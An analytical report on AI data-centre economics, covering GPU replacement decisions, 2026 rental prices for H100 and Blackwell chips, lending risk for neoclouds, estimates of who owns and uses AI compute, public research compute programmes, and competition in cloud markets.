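An operator with spare power and space should keep a chip for as long as it earns more than it costs to run. The purchase price doesn't matter, because switching the chip off won't recover it.

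An H100's running costs are low, at about 20 cents an hour: 12 cents for electricity at full power and 8 cents for upkeep. *Rearchitecting the Datacenter Lifecycle for AI*, a cost model by a university researcher and three Microsoft engineers, puts the power of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts and its maintenance, networking and software at $5,800 a year. The electricity estimate also uses Epoch AI's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and its 14% addition for cooling and other overheads.

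The exception is a chip that someone else wants to buy. If an old chip will earn 50 cents an hour after running costs for two more years, it will make about $8,800 in total. An owner who is offered $10,000 for it should sell.

### The rule when power is the limit

If a site has no spare power, a new chip can go in only when an old one comes out. The operator should compare what each chip earns per kilowatt, after costs. Those costs include the new chip's purchase price, because the operator hasn't spent that money yet. The table shows an invented example, in dollars per hour for each kilowatt.

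| | Old chip | New chip | New chip with lower earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $2.00 | $4.00 | $3.40 |
| Running cost | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Capital cost | none left to decide | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| What remains | $1.80 | $2.30 | $1.70 |

For each kilowatt of power, replacing the old chip makes money only if the new one earns more than $3.50 an hour, which is 1.75 times what the old one earns. At $4.00, replacement gains 50 cents an hour, and at $3.40 it loses 10 cents.

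The cost of replacing chips reduces the gain. If the space is out of use for 60 days, the operator loses about $2,600 of net earnings per kilowatt. New chips may also need new cooling, which costs $2,500 per kilowatt in Stojkovic and colleagues' model. Spread over five years, these two costs total about 12 cents an hour per kilowatt, which leaves a gain of 38 cents.

The operator may also do better by waiting. Suppose next year's chip will earn $5.20 per kilowatt at the same costs, leaving $3.50 after running costs and the purchase price. An operator who still has the old chip will replace it then, but one who has already bought this year's chip will keep it, because it earns $3.80 after running costs and is already paid for. If earnings don't change after that, waiting yields an average of $3.16 an hour over five years, compared with $2.30 for replacing now.

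Replacement also becomes less attractive when earnings fall for all chips. If both chips in the first comparison earn 25% less, each leaves $1.30, so replacing the old one gains nothing. Lower computing prices can therefore make it worth keeping old chips longer, provided they still cover their running costs.

Whether to replace a chip also depends on the size of the model it serves. Stojkovic and colleagues found that an A100 running a Llama model with 70 billion weights produced about a third as much goodput per watt as an H100. With a 1-billion-weight model, it produced 18% less than the H100. At the costs in the example, an operator short of power should replace A100s that serve the large model and keep those that serve the small one.

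Some operators can also find power for new chips without removing old ones. In *Hardware Lifecycle-Aware Power Planning in Commercial Hyperscale Datacenters*, Li, Piga and colleagues explain that planners can use daily measurements to refine the power budgets of older servers. Meta, where several of them work, keeps older servers for budgetary and environmental reasons. If servers allotted 10 kilowatts never draw more than 8, the same supply could run 25% more of them.

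Judged on energy use alone, chips might be worth replacing much sooner. *CEO-DC* (2025) cites a proposal to replace GPUs every two years, because their energy efficiency in inference doubles every three years. At that rate, a two-year-old design uses about 59% more electricity than its successor for the same work, so replacing it cuts its electricity bill by about 37%. On the earlier estimate for Nvidia's Rubin chips, this would save about 21 cents an hour, while shortening the equipment's life from four years to two would add $3.60 an hour to its cost. The electricity savings alone therefore don't cover the cost of replacing chips this often, though doing so may reduce carbon emissions.

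### What 2026 rental prices say about old chips

Some people expected old chips to lose their value quickly. Jensen Huang joked in March 2025 that once Nvidia's Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, nobody would take the previous generation, which includes the H100, even for free. That November, the investor Michael Burry argued that AI chips last only two or three years and that cloud companies inflate their profits by assuming they last longer.

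The H100 first shipped in late 2022, so its price in late 2026 is a fair test. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported on an index of completed rentals from neoclouds, which had risen 4.6% in the 30 days to 16 October. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave these figures for 28 November:

| Chip | Price per hour | Change in a week |
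|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | up 2.1% |
| H200 | $6.88 | up 14.7% |
| B200 | $9.52 | up 4.7% |
| B300 | $10.85 | down 5.7% |

The forecast was wrong, at least on this timescale. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 rented out all year would bring in about $22,000 after running costs, nearly half of the $47,000 that Stojkovic and colleagues assume one GPU's share of a new server costs.

But scarcity probably explains much of this price. Nishball and colleagues estimated earlier that a well-tuned GB300 processes about 17 times as many tokens as an H100. If customers cared only about tokens, and a GB300 rented for the same price as a B300, an H100 would be worth about 64 cents an hour. It would still cover its running costs at that price, but an owner short of power would have a strong reason to replace it. Customers pay more than four times as much, presumably because they can't get enough new chips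 or because the GB300's advantage is smaller for their work.

By late November there were signs that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" over the preceding weeks. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said that some AI startups were trying to pass on servers they had rented. According to Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, one of the sellers earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business, so business failure doesn't explain why it is selling.

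### Why price measures disagree

Those reports don't necessarily contradict the price rises in the table, because "the price of an H100" can refer to several different things.

Contract length is one reason. Faisal says prices for multi-year rentals were falling, which can happen while the price of a chip for next week rises. A customer who needs chips immediately pays for whatever is free now, while a customer who signs for three years is also betting on how many chips Nvidia will ship in that time. The Cape Fear Advisors figures cited earlier put short contracts at two to four times the yearly price of five-year ones.

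Asking prices also differ from the prices customers pay. In mid-October, when completed rentals averaged $2.74, the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% more. That median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, and a listing counts even if nobody rents at that price. If a provider gives discounts privately without changing its advertised price, a survey of advertised prices won't show the drop in what customers pay.

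The method of averaging also matters, because the index of completed rentals gives more weight to large deals. Suppose one customer rents 10,000 chips at $2.50 an hour and nine others rent 10 each at $3.50. The volume-weighted average is $2.51, but the median deal is $3.50.

Customers may also pay more for chips in large, closely connected groups, which they need for training. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports Elon Musk's claim that rents were rising sharply for large clusters with fast links and falling for smaller clusters without them. Musk's companies own very large clusters, so this claim needs support from someone with less at stake.

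EconoTimes doesn't name the firms behind its indices or explain the method behind the "implied" prices for November. The H100's apparent rise from $2.74 in October to $2.95 in November may just reflect two different methods. The H200 figure also looks odd, because the chip has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and about 1.4 times the memory bandwidth, but its price was 2.3 times as high and rose by nearly 15% in a week. A few unusual deals could produce such a number.

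### A model of replacement over 15 years

Stojkovic and colleagues used simulation to look for the cheapest replacement policy. Their simulated operator serves language models from 2015 to 2030, with demand starting at 100,000 requests a second and growing 15% a year. For each type of GPU, the simulation estimates throughput from arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, with a limit of 400 milliseconds for the first token and 100 milliseconds for each later one. In tests with Llama 3 models, these estimates were within 5% of measurements on real chips. The operator buys the fewest chips that can meet demand.

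The researchers tried keeping each generation for zero to ten years, where zero means never buying it. They ran 10,000 trials, randomly varying demand, model size, chip prices, electricity prices and other inputs. The baseline was to replace every server after five years, which is close to the best policy for ordinary servers.

For AI chips, many replacement policies beat the baseline by 15–20%. Moving quickly from Nvidia's V100 to the A100 saved money because the A100 was much better. For most generations before the B100, keeping chips for more than six years was cost-effective. The cheapest plan skipped the B100 and B200 and kept H100s and H200s for longer. *An opportunity to improve Data Center Efficiency* (2025) also found, in a case study of servers, that flexible replacement dates balance cost and performance better than a fixed cycle.

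The best replacement policy depended on how fast chips improved and models grew:

| Chip improvement | Models grow slowly | Models grow steadily | Models grow fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8 years, skip generations | 8 years, skip generations | 8 years, skip generations |
| Steady | 4 years, buy new | 5 years, buy new | 4 years, skip generations |
| Fast | 4 years, buy new | 4 years, buy new | 3 years, buy new |

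The headline saving of up to 40% depends not only on replacement but also on cheaper power, cooling and network designs, and on software that matches work to the right chips. Stojkovic and colleagues put the savings at 15% for building, 23% for buying and replacing hardware, and 19% for operation. If these savings were independent, they would combine to 47%, so a total of 40% allows for some overlap. However, they also report that software measures alone cut costs by more than 60%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

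The model's most doubtful assumption is that demand grows 15% a year. Stojkovic and colleagues report that their best policy stays the best if growth is up to 50% higher or lower, but that covers growth of only up to 22.5% a year. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it would increase its AI capacity by over 80% in a year. The model also assumes that electricity costs 2 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than half of Epoch AI's figure, which slightly favours old chips. Its prices come from public sources, and Stojkovic and colleagues consider the comparisons between policies more reliable than the dollar amounts.

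Skipping the B200 would have been costly at November's rental prices. An H100 earned about $2.75 an hour after running costs and drew 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server. A B200 earned about $7.80 an hour after all its costs, which SemiAnalysis' figures imply were $1.73 an hour. It would have to draw 3.6 kilowatts to earn as little per kilowatt as the H100, and it draws far less. Those prices may not last for the B200's whole life. Even so, the model minimises the cost of meeting a fixed demand, which is a different problem from the one facing an operator with more customers than power.

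### Why Microsoft buys in stages

Nadella said in October 2025 that Microsoft buys some Nvidia chips each year and keeps modernising its fleet, rather than buy one version and "load up for all the gigawatts we have". Later chips usually give more output per dollar, as the earlier example of five yearly purchases showed, so an operator that fills every site at once misses that improvement.

Buildings last much longer than chips. Hood put a building's life at 15 to 20 years, so it may hold three or four generations of chips. Construction is slow, so Microsoft has to commit to a building early, but it can decide about later generations of chips when it knows their prices and how many customers it has. Buying in stages also spreads out replacements. If a company installs 20,000 chips a year instead of 100,000 in one year, it replaces about a fifth of the fleet each year rather than all of it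 at once.

Hood's other reason was to limit risk. Microsoft buys the chips for a large contract only when the contract starts, so it has time to see whether the customer can still pay. She also said that the life of short-lived equipment is "quite matched" to the length of the contracts. That is true for customers who buy a chip's output for its whole life, but the average remaining length across all of Microsoft's commercial contracts was only about two years. A two-year contract covers a third of a six-year accounting life, after which Microsoft needs another customer at a good price.

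When demand exceeds supply, a company that buys in stages turns customers away while it waits for better chips. Staged buying also leaves Microsoft with more chip generations to support. Microsoft has still been buying heavily, and Fitzgerald puts its 2026 plan at about $170 billion. Microsoft lowered that figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because demand had weakened.

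### What falling rents would do to borrowers

When rents fall, a company that paid cash for its chips loses profit, but one that borrowed may be unable to repay its lenders, even if the chips still earn far more than they cost to run.

Suppose a neocloud buys a chip and its share of the server for $50,000 and borrows $40,000 of that at 10% interest. It repays the loan in five equal yearly instalments of about $10,600. Electricity, space and staff cost $4,000 a year, and customers rent the chip 80% of the time.

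| Rent per hour | Yearly income | After running costs | After the loan payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $21,000 | $17,000 | $6,500 |
| $2.00 | $14,000 | $10,000 | –$500 |
| $1.00 | $7,000 | $3,000 | –$7,500 |

A one-third fall in rent eliminates the surplus and makes the chip worth less as security for the loan. After two years, the company still owes about $26,000. If the chip has three more years of use, the present value of its future earnings is about $42,000 at a rent of $3.00, but only $25,000 at $2.00. At the lower rent, the lender could take the chip and still not recover everything it is owed.

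Bankruptcies wouldn't necessarily bring rents back up. At $1.00 an hour, the chip still earns $3,000 a year after running costs, so a lender that repossessed it or a buyer who got it cheaply would keep renting it out. The number of chips on the market would stay the same, and the new owner could charge less than competitors who still had loans to repay.

Long contracts protect borrowers for a while if their customers can pay. But startups that rent more capacity than they need can resell it in competition with the companies they rent from. When the contracts end, the chips' owners have to find new customers at the lower price.

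Lenders' exposure can be large even for a single machine. EconoTimes cites Chinese filings showing a rack of GB300 chips securing a $14 million loan. Bernstein estimates a rack of the newer Rubin chips at $9.1 million. US export controls may have raised the price of such racks in China. If so, relaxing the controls would reduce the value of the lender's collateral.

The hyperscalers are in a stronger position. In the quarter it reported in October 2025, Microsoft generated $45.1 billion in cash from operations and paid $19.4 billion for property and equipment. It also took on $11.1 billion of finance leases, mainly for large data centres, which it has to keep paying for regardless of chip rental prices.

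## Measuring who owns the chips and who gets to use them

Few companies own enough chips to face the choices described so far. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the computing power in the AI chips it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But other companies use much of that power. The five AI developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half of the world's total.

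### Owning, using and controlling

One company can own chips that another uses, as at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. It belongs to SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents and the rent, which also covers part of a second site, at up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX's share of ownership stays the same, but applied to Epoch AI's figures for December 2025, the deal would raise Anthropic's use from 1.19 million H100-equivalents to 1.49 million and cut SpaceX's from 615,000 to 315,000. Anthropic decides what runs on the chips until the contract ends, when control returns to SpaceX.

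A company can also control chips that it neither owns nor uses to run its own models. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and re-rents them to its customers, so it chooses who gets them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns those chips to the neoclouds, which understates how much capacity Microsoft controls.

Even who "uses" a chip can be ambiguous. When a business sends requests to an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft runs the model and OpenAI gets a share of the revenue. Epoch AI leaves these requests out of OpenAI's total. Including them would raise the total by about 25%, or 50% at most.

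A sale can change the ownership figures without changing who uses the chips. Epoch AI has so far counted every TPU as Google's, but Anthropic is buying about 400,000 Ironwood TPUs, each equivalent to 2.3 H100s. Moving that much capacity from Google to Anthropic would cut the hyperscalers' share of the 2025 total from 71% to about 66%, although Anthropic could have run the same models on rented TPUs.

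### How concentrated ownership is

The simplest measure of concentration adds up the shares of the largest owners, as the 71% figure does, but it ignores how ownership is divided among them. The Herfindahl index squares each owner's percentage share and adds the squares, so large owners count for more. If five companies own 20% each, the index is 5 × 400 = 2,000. If one owns 80% and the other four own 5% each, their combined share is still 100%, but the index is 6,500.

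The table combines several Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. The figures for Google and China come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The third and last rows are what remains after subtracting the others.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
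| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 million | 35% |
| Chinese companies | 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| SpaceX | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

If Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle own equal amounts, the index is just over 1,200, about the same as for eight equal owners. An uneven split among the three would raise it somewhat. Ownership is therefore concentrated, but no single company dominates.

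### How reliable the estimates are

Most companies don't publish chip counts, so Epoch AI estimates them from sales, using the steps in its *Methodology*. For Meta, it starts with analysts' estimates that Meta accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's revenue through 2024. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, and Meta presumably bought little else, so its share of data-centre sales was 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11%. Epoch AI raised this share to about 13% for 2025 because Meta's capital spending grew quickly.

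The next step is to convert revenue into chip counts. Hyperscalers pay roughly 5–10% less than other customers. Because they buy about half of Nvidia's output, a 10% discount makes the average price 95% of the full price. A hyperscaler pays 90%, so it gets 95 ÷ 90, or 1.056, times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer. Epoch AI then runs the calculation many times with different inputs and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of results. For Google's TPUs, the estimate is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

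It is sometimes clear which of two companies owns more chips even when their estimated ranges overlap. Suppose one company bought 20% of Nvidia's chips and another bought 15%, but total sales were anywhere from 10 to 14 million. The first company has 2 to 2.8 million chips and the second has 1.5 to 2.1 million. These ranges overlap, but the first company has more chips whatever the total.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers smuggled in 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia had already sold these chips, so the world total includes them, mostly under "everyone else". Counting them as Chinese would raise China's share from about 5% to between 6.5% and 13% but leave the hyperscalers' share at 71%.

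The tracked chips also exclude Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA, so the hyperscalers' true share may be slightly higher. But an Epoch AI newsletter put the five companies' share at about two-thirds of the total, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. Their share is therefore uncertain by at least a few percentage points, but both estimates show it rising by 7 or 8 points.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

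H100-equivalents measure only a chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic, while decode depends more on memory bandwidth. Chips can rank very differently on the two measures, according to their makers' specifications.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth, with the H100 as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Google Ironwood | 2.3 | 2.2 |

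The H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, is the clearest example of the problem. A million H20s add only 150,000 H100-equivalents to China's total but have as much memory bandwidth as 1.2 million H100s. Counting in H100-equivalents probably understates how many users Chinese companies can serve, though it is a fairer guide to how much training they can do.

Counting in H100-equivalents can also undervalue new systems. Epoch AI counts a Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100s, but in the comparison by Nishball and colleagues cited earlier, a well-tuned GB300, the newest Blackwell type, processed about 17 times as many tokens as a well-tuned H100. Much of that gain comes from faster links between chips, lower precision and better software, which the unit doesn't measure. An owner's share of H100-equivalents therefore doesn't measure its share of the tokens the world can produce.

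### How much the leading developers use

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave these estimates of the computing power that five developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
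| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is among the most certain because the company has disclosed its data centres' power capacity, which reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use chips to rank posts and adverts, and Google rents many out.

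The evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity conflicts. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, or 74% of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was a little over 40% of OpenAI's. If computing power were proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, which is below the table's range. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year, which would explain a large fleet in December and a small bill for the year.

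The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31% of the 20 million sold by then, but some of the chips sold were still in warehouses or half-finished buildings. If chips take three months to enter service, about 16 million were running, and the developers used 38% of them. If they take six months, only 12 million were running, and the share rises to 51%. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five developers probably used less than half therefore depends partly on how fast companies install chips.

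The rest of the world's chips serve smaller AI developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, and work in fields such as biology and robotics. The leading developers may take some of this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's has been growing threefold. In Epoch AI's illustration, if Anthropic and OpenAI started with 20% of the total and kept up that difference, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. Once they used most of the world's chips, they could grow only as fast as total supply, and spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year.

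### How Microsoft shares out scarce chips

When customers want more chips than a cloud company has, it can raise prices, make customers wait or decide whom to serve first. Microsoft's shortage has lasted longer than the company expected. In October 2025 it forecast that the shortage would last until at least June 2026 (Foley 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*). In July 2026, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said demand still exceeded supply "in a relatively extreme moment".

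Hood has been unusually open about how Microsoft allocates new GPUs. They go first to its Copilot products and then to its research teams, and Azure customers get the rest. On the January call, she told investors to read Microsoft's forecast of Azure's growth as a measure of how much capacity it had decided to give Azure. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, argued that a Copilot subscriber deserves as much attention as an Azure customer, and that Microsoft doesn't want to maximise just one of its businesses. Millward reported that in October 2025 Nadella defended turning down some business because Microsoft has to fund its own research and models.

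Suppose a cloud company that follows this order expects 100,000 new chips. It has promised 50,000 to customers with long contracts, and it needs 20,000 for its own products and 15,000 for research, which leaves 15,000 for everyone else. If a supplier delivers 10,000 chips late and the company still fills the first three allocations in full, everyone else gets only 5,000. A 10% shortfall in supply therefore cuts the allocation for these remaining customers by 67%.

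Outside providers delayed some of Microsoft's capacity in the September quarter, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*. Microsoft's capital spending that quarter was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites reports by Bloomberg and CNBC that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with neoclouds.

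Customers see error messages when a region runs out of capacity and their requests for machines fail. Foley (2026), in *Compass Point*, published a checklist for Azure users in this situation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, reports that Microsoft executives told Business Insider in July that Copilot was getting capacity before Azure customers, even as the company raised its cloud sales quotas by 30%. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Lost Clients Expose A Global AI Compute Shortage* (2026), which is weaker evidence because it is a newsletter article, says Microsoft turned some customers away and plans to triple its capacity to more than 38 gigawatts by 2032.

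Capital spending is an imperfect guide to how quickly the shortage will ease, because a company can report less of it while adding as much capacity as before. In July, Microsoft extended the accounting life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. This turns many future leases from finance leases, which count as capital spending, into operating leases, which don't. Microsoft's capital spending forecast for 2026 therefore fell to about $175 billion, although its building plans hadn't changed.

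### What long contracts reserve

Long contracts give a few customers priority access to chips. By January 2026, such contracts already covered many of the GPUs that Microsoft was buying. Its backlog of signed commercial contracts grew from $392 billion in October 2025 to $625 billion in January, mostly because of OpenAI, and reached $678 billion in July.

OpenAI's importance to Microsoft looks very different depending on the measure.

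| Measure | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's revenue, September quarter of 2026 | about 11% |
| Azure's revenue, same quarter | 30% at most |
| Microsoft's AI revenue | around 70% |
| Signed backlog, January 2026 | about 45% |
| Signed backlog, July 2026 | at least 32% |

*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) is the source of the first figure and reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion that quarter. Dividing all $10 billion by Azure's $33.2 billion gives the second figure. The third comes from an analysis of Microsoft's filings, reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026).

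OpenAI's share of the July backlog is calculated from growth rates. The total backlog grew 84% in a year to $678 billion, so it was about $368 billion a year earlier. Excluding OpenAI's contracts, it grew 25%. Even if none of the earlier backlog came from OpenAI, other customers' contracts can't have exceeded $461 billion in July, which leaves at least $217 billion for OpenAI.

A backlog measures promised payments, not chips in service, and Microsoft's includes office software. The payments are also spread over many years, and in January Microsoft expected to earn about a quarter of its backlog within 12 months. At that pace, OpenAI's $280 billion would bring in $70 billion a year, but in the September quarter OpenAI was paying at a rate of $40 billion a year. Much of its contract is therefore probably for capacity that Microsoft hasn't yet delivered. Unless OpenAI can't pay, smaller customers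 will find some future data centres already full when they open.

### Who is at the back of the queue

The evidence on start-ups is mostly anecdotal. Azure's capacity errors affect customers without reservations, and Epoch AI reported in May that GPU rental prices had risen about 30% during the year. Reserving 1,000 H100s for three years at $2 an hour each means committing to pay about $53 million, which few young companies can do, but some well-funded start-ups have rented more than they need.

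Universities have less money and often share a small number of chips. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed a small sample of 50 academic researchers. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower, and only about one in ten had access to H100s. Through careful engineering, Khandelwal's team also reproduced a language model with a billion weights on four GPUs in 18 days, using 72 GPU-days instead of the original 192. Leading models, however, are hundreds of times larger.

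For the 2024 study *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins checked which types of GPU the largest cloud companies offered in each of their regions. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training advanced models, while "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running them. Most countries are "Compute Deserts", with no GPUs in these public clouds. Later data from the same Oxford group, which The New York Times reported in June 2025, showed AI data centres in only 32 countries, about a sixth of the total. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the AI data centres that other organisations could use.

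These maps show where the chips are, not how many there are, so a small site counts as much as a huge one. They also leave out private data centres. A country that hosts a Microsoft data centre doesn't own it, though it can apply its laws there.

Governments have responded with national projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI". These projects brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and Nvidia said the main buyers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. This spending by rich countries is spreading chip ownership beyond the United States but doing little for the poorest countries.

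### How large the public programmes are

Several governments are paying for computers that researchers can use without buying their own. In the UK, the largest machine in the AI Research Resource is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, each about as fast as an H100. The government plans to expand the resource 20-fold by 2030. In the United States, the task force that designed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) asked in 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years. In 2025, the European Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

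The table converts these plans to H100-equivalents, counting each new chip as 2.5 H100s. For the NAIRR, it assumes the whole budget buys chips at $50,000 each, including networking. This is generous because the plan also had to cover staff, data and electricity.

| Programme | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI's use in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| UK resource after a 20-fold expansion | 109,000 | 6% |
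| NAIRR at the proposed budget | 130,000 | 7% |
| Five EU gigafactories | 1,250,000 | 72% |

Microsoft spends the NAIRR's entire six-year budget in just over five days. Only the gigafactories approach the size of a leading developer's fleet, and private investors would pay for most of them and expect to sell the capacity. Their 1.25 million H100-equivalents are about 6% of the world's total at the end of 2025, but their share would be much smaller by the time they open. If the world's total triples each year, their share would fall to 2% after one year and 0.7% after two.

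The smaller programmes can still make a large difference to academics. Divided among 200 projects, Isambard-AI gives each one 27 GPUs full-time, far more than many researchers have now. The whole machine could train a model as large as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about 106 days, but no one else could use it during that time. This assumes that the training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as outside estimates suggest, and that each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Public programmes of this size can support many modest experiments but are poorly suited to competing with frontier developers.

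### What cheap tokens and open models change

Most people who want AI need answers rather than chips, and answers are getting cheaper. Kimi K3 commonly costs $1.13 per million tokens, so $1,000 buys about 880 million tokens of coding-agent work. The customer doesn't need a reservation or an engineering team, and a distant data centre adds only a fraction of a second of delay. On this view, the concentration of chips matters little to most users.

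The argument is strong for some activities and weak for others.

| Activity | What it requires | Effect of cheap tokens and open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Building applications or analysing documents | A model's answers | Large |
| Testing how a model behaves | Many answers | Large |
| Studying how a model works inside | The weights and at least one server | Open weights help, cheap tokens don't |
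| Adapting a model to a language or task | The weights and some chips for hours or weeks | Moderate |
| Developing a new frontier model | A very large fleet for months | Small |
| Guaranteeing a country's own supply | Chips under local control | Small |

For the third activity, a well-funded laboratory could afford a server that runs Kimi K3, which Wickham estimates at $23,000 a month. If the weights were not open, the laboratory would need the developer's permission, however many chips it had.

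Developing new models is different because the final training run is only part of the work. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing power for research and training and the rest for serving users. Half of its December total is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 160 times the size of Isambard-AI. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. An outsider can buy the resulting model's tokens cheaply but can't repeat those experiments or choose different ones. Open-weight models let others build on the results, as long as a company with enough chips keeps releasing them.

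Cheap tokens don't protect users from losing access. A hospital in a country without AI data centres can use a foreign model, but the provider can raise its price, withdraw the service or put other customers first in a shortage. An open-weight model lets the hospital switch to another host. But if no foreign host will serve the hospital, it can't use the model unless someone in the country has the chips to run it.

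## Judging whether the cloud market is competitive

A few companies can own most of the chips and still compete hard with one another. To find out whether they do, a competition authority defines the market, measures each company's power in it, and looks for conduct that harms rivals or customers. If it finds a problem, it chooses a remedy. The UK and the EU have examined cloud computing this way. Most of their findings are about ordinary cloud services, so they apply only partly to AI inference.

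### Defining the market

A market consists of the products that customers treat as substitutes. To define one, authorities often ask whether a company that sold all of a product would profit from raising its price by about 5%. Suppose one company rented out every AI chip and raised the rent from $3.00 an hour to $3.15. If a busy chip costs 20 cents an hour to run, the company loses $2.80 on each chip-hour that customers stop renting and gains 15 cents on each one they keep. The increase is profitable only if rentals fall by less than about 5%. If they would fall by more, customers have good substitutes and the market is wider than chip rental.

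The test works badly in a shortage. A company with a waiting list can raise its price and still rent out every chip, even if it has many competitors. A competition authority that tested chip rental in 2026 could therefore mistake scarcity for market power.

*Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), treats infrastructure services, such as processing and storage, as a separate market from platform services, which customers use to build and run applications. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on both in 2024. The CMA found that renting AI chips is not a substitute for ordinary infrastructure, and that the few customers who rent them are mostly AI developers. A neocloud that rents out only GPUs therefore puts little pressure on the price of Amazon's databases.

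Inference itself could fall into several markets, with very different amounts of choice.

| What the customer buys | Who else could supply it |
|---|---|
| Chips by the hour | Hyperscalers and neoclouds with free capacity |
| Tokens from an open-weight model | Any host with suitable chips |
| Tokens from one closed model | Its developer and the clouds that the developer allows to sell it |
| An AI service tied to a company's stored data and logins | Mainly the cloud that already holds them |

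Authorities disagree about how much AI affects the choice of cloud. In July 2025, the CMA found that AI played a limited role. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position* (2026) called the AI tools and partnerships of Amazon and Microsoft "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". The market may have changed in those eleven months, but outsiders can't tell how much that explains the difference because the Commission's announcement didn't include its evidence.

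### Measuring market power

The CMA put Microsoft's and Amazon Web Services' (AWS) 2024 shares of infrastructure services across the UK and the European Economic Area at 30–40% each, and Google's at 5–10%. The low ends of those ranges give a Herfindahl index of at least 900 + 900 + 25 = 1,825, just above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in US merger guidelines. Ordinary cloud services are therefore more concentrated than the ownership of AI chips, for which the index was about 1,200.

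Worldwide shares are lower. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) gives 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google.

High profits over many years are better evidence of market power than market shares are, because strong competition should drive profits down. The CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years. It calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year, but it didn't estimate how much customers actually overpay.

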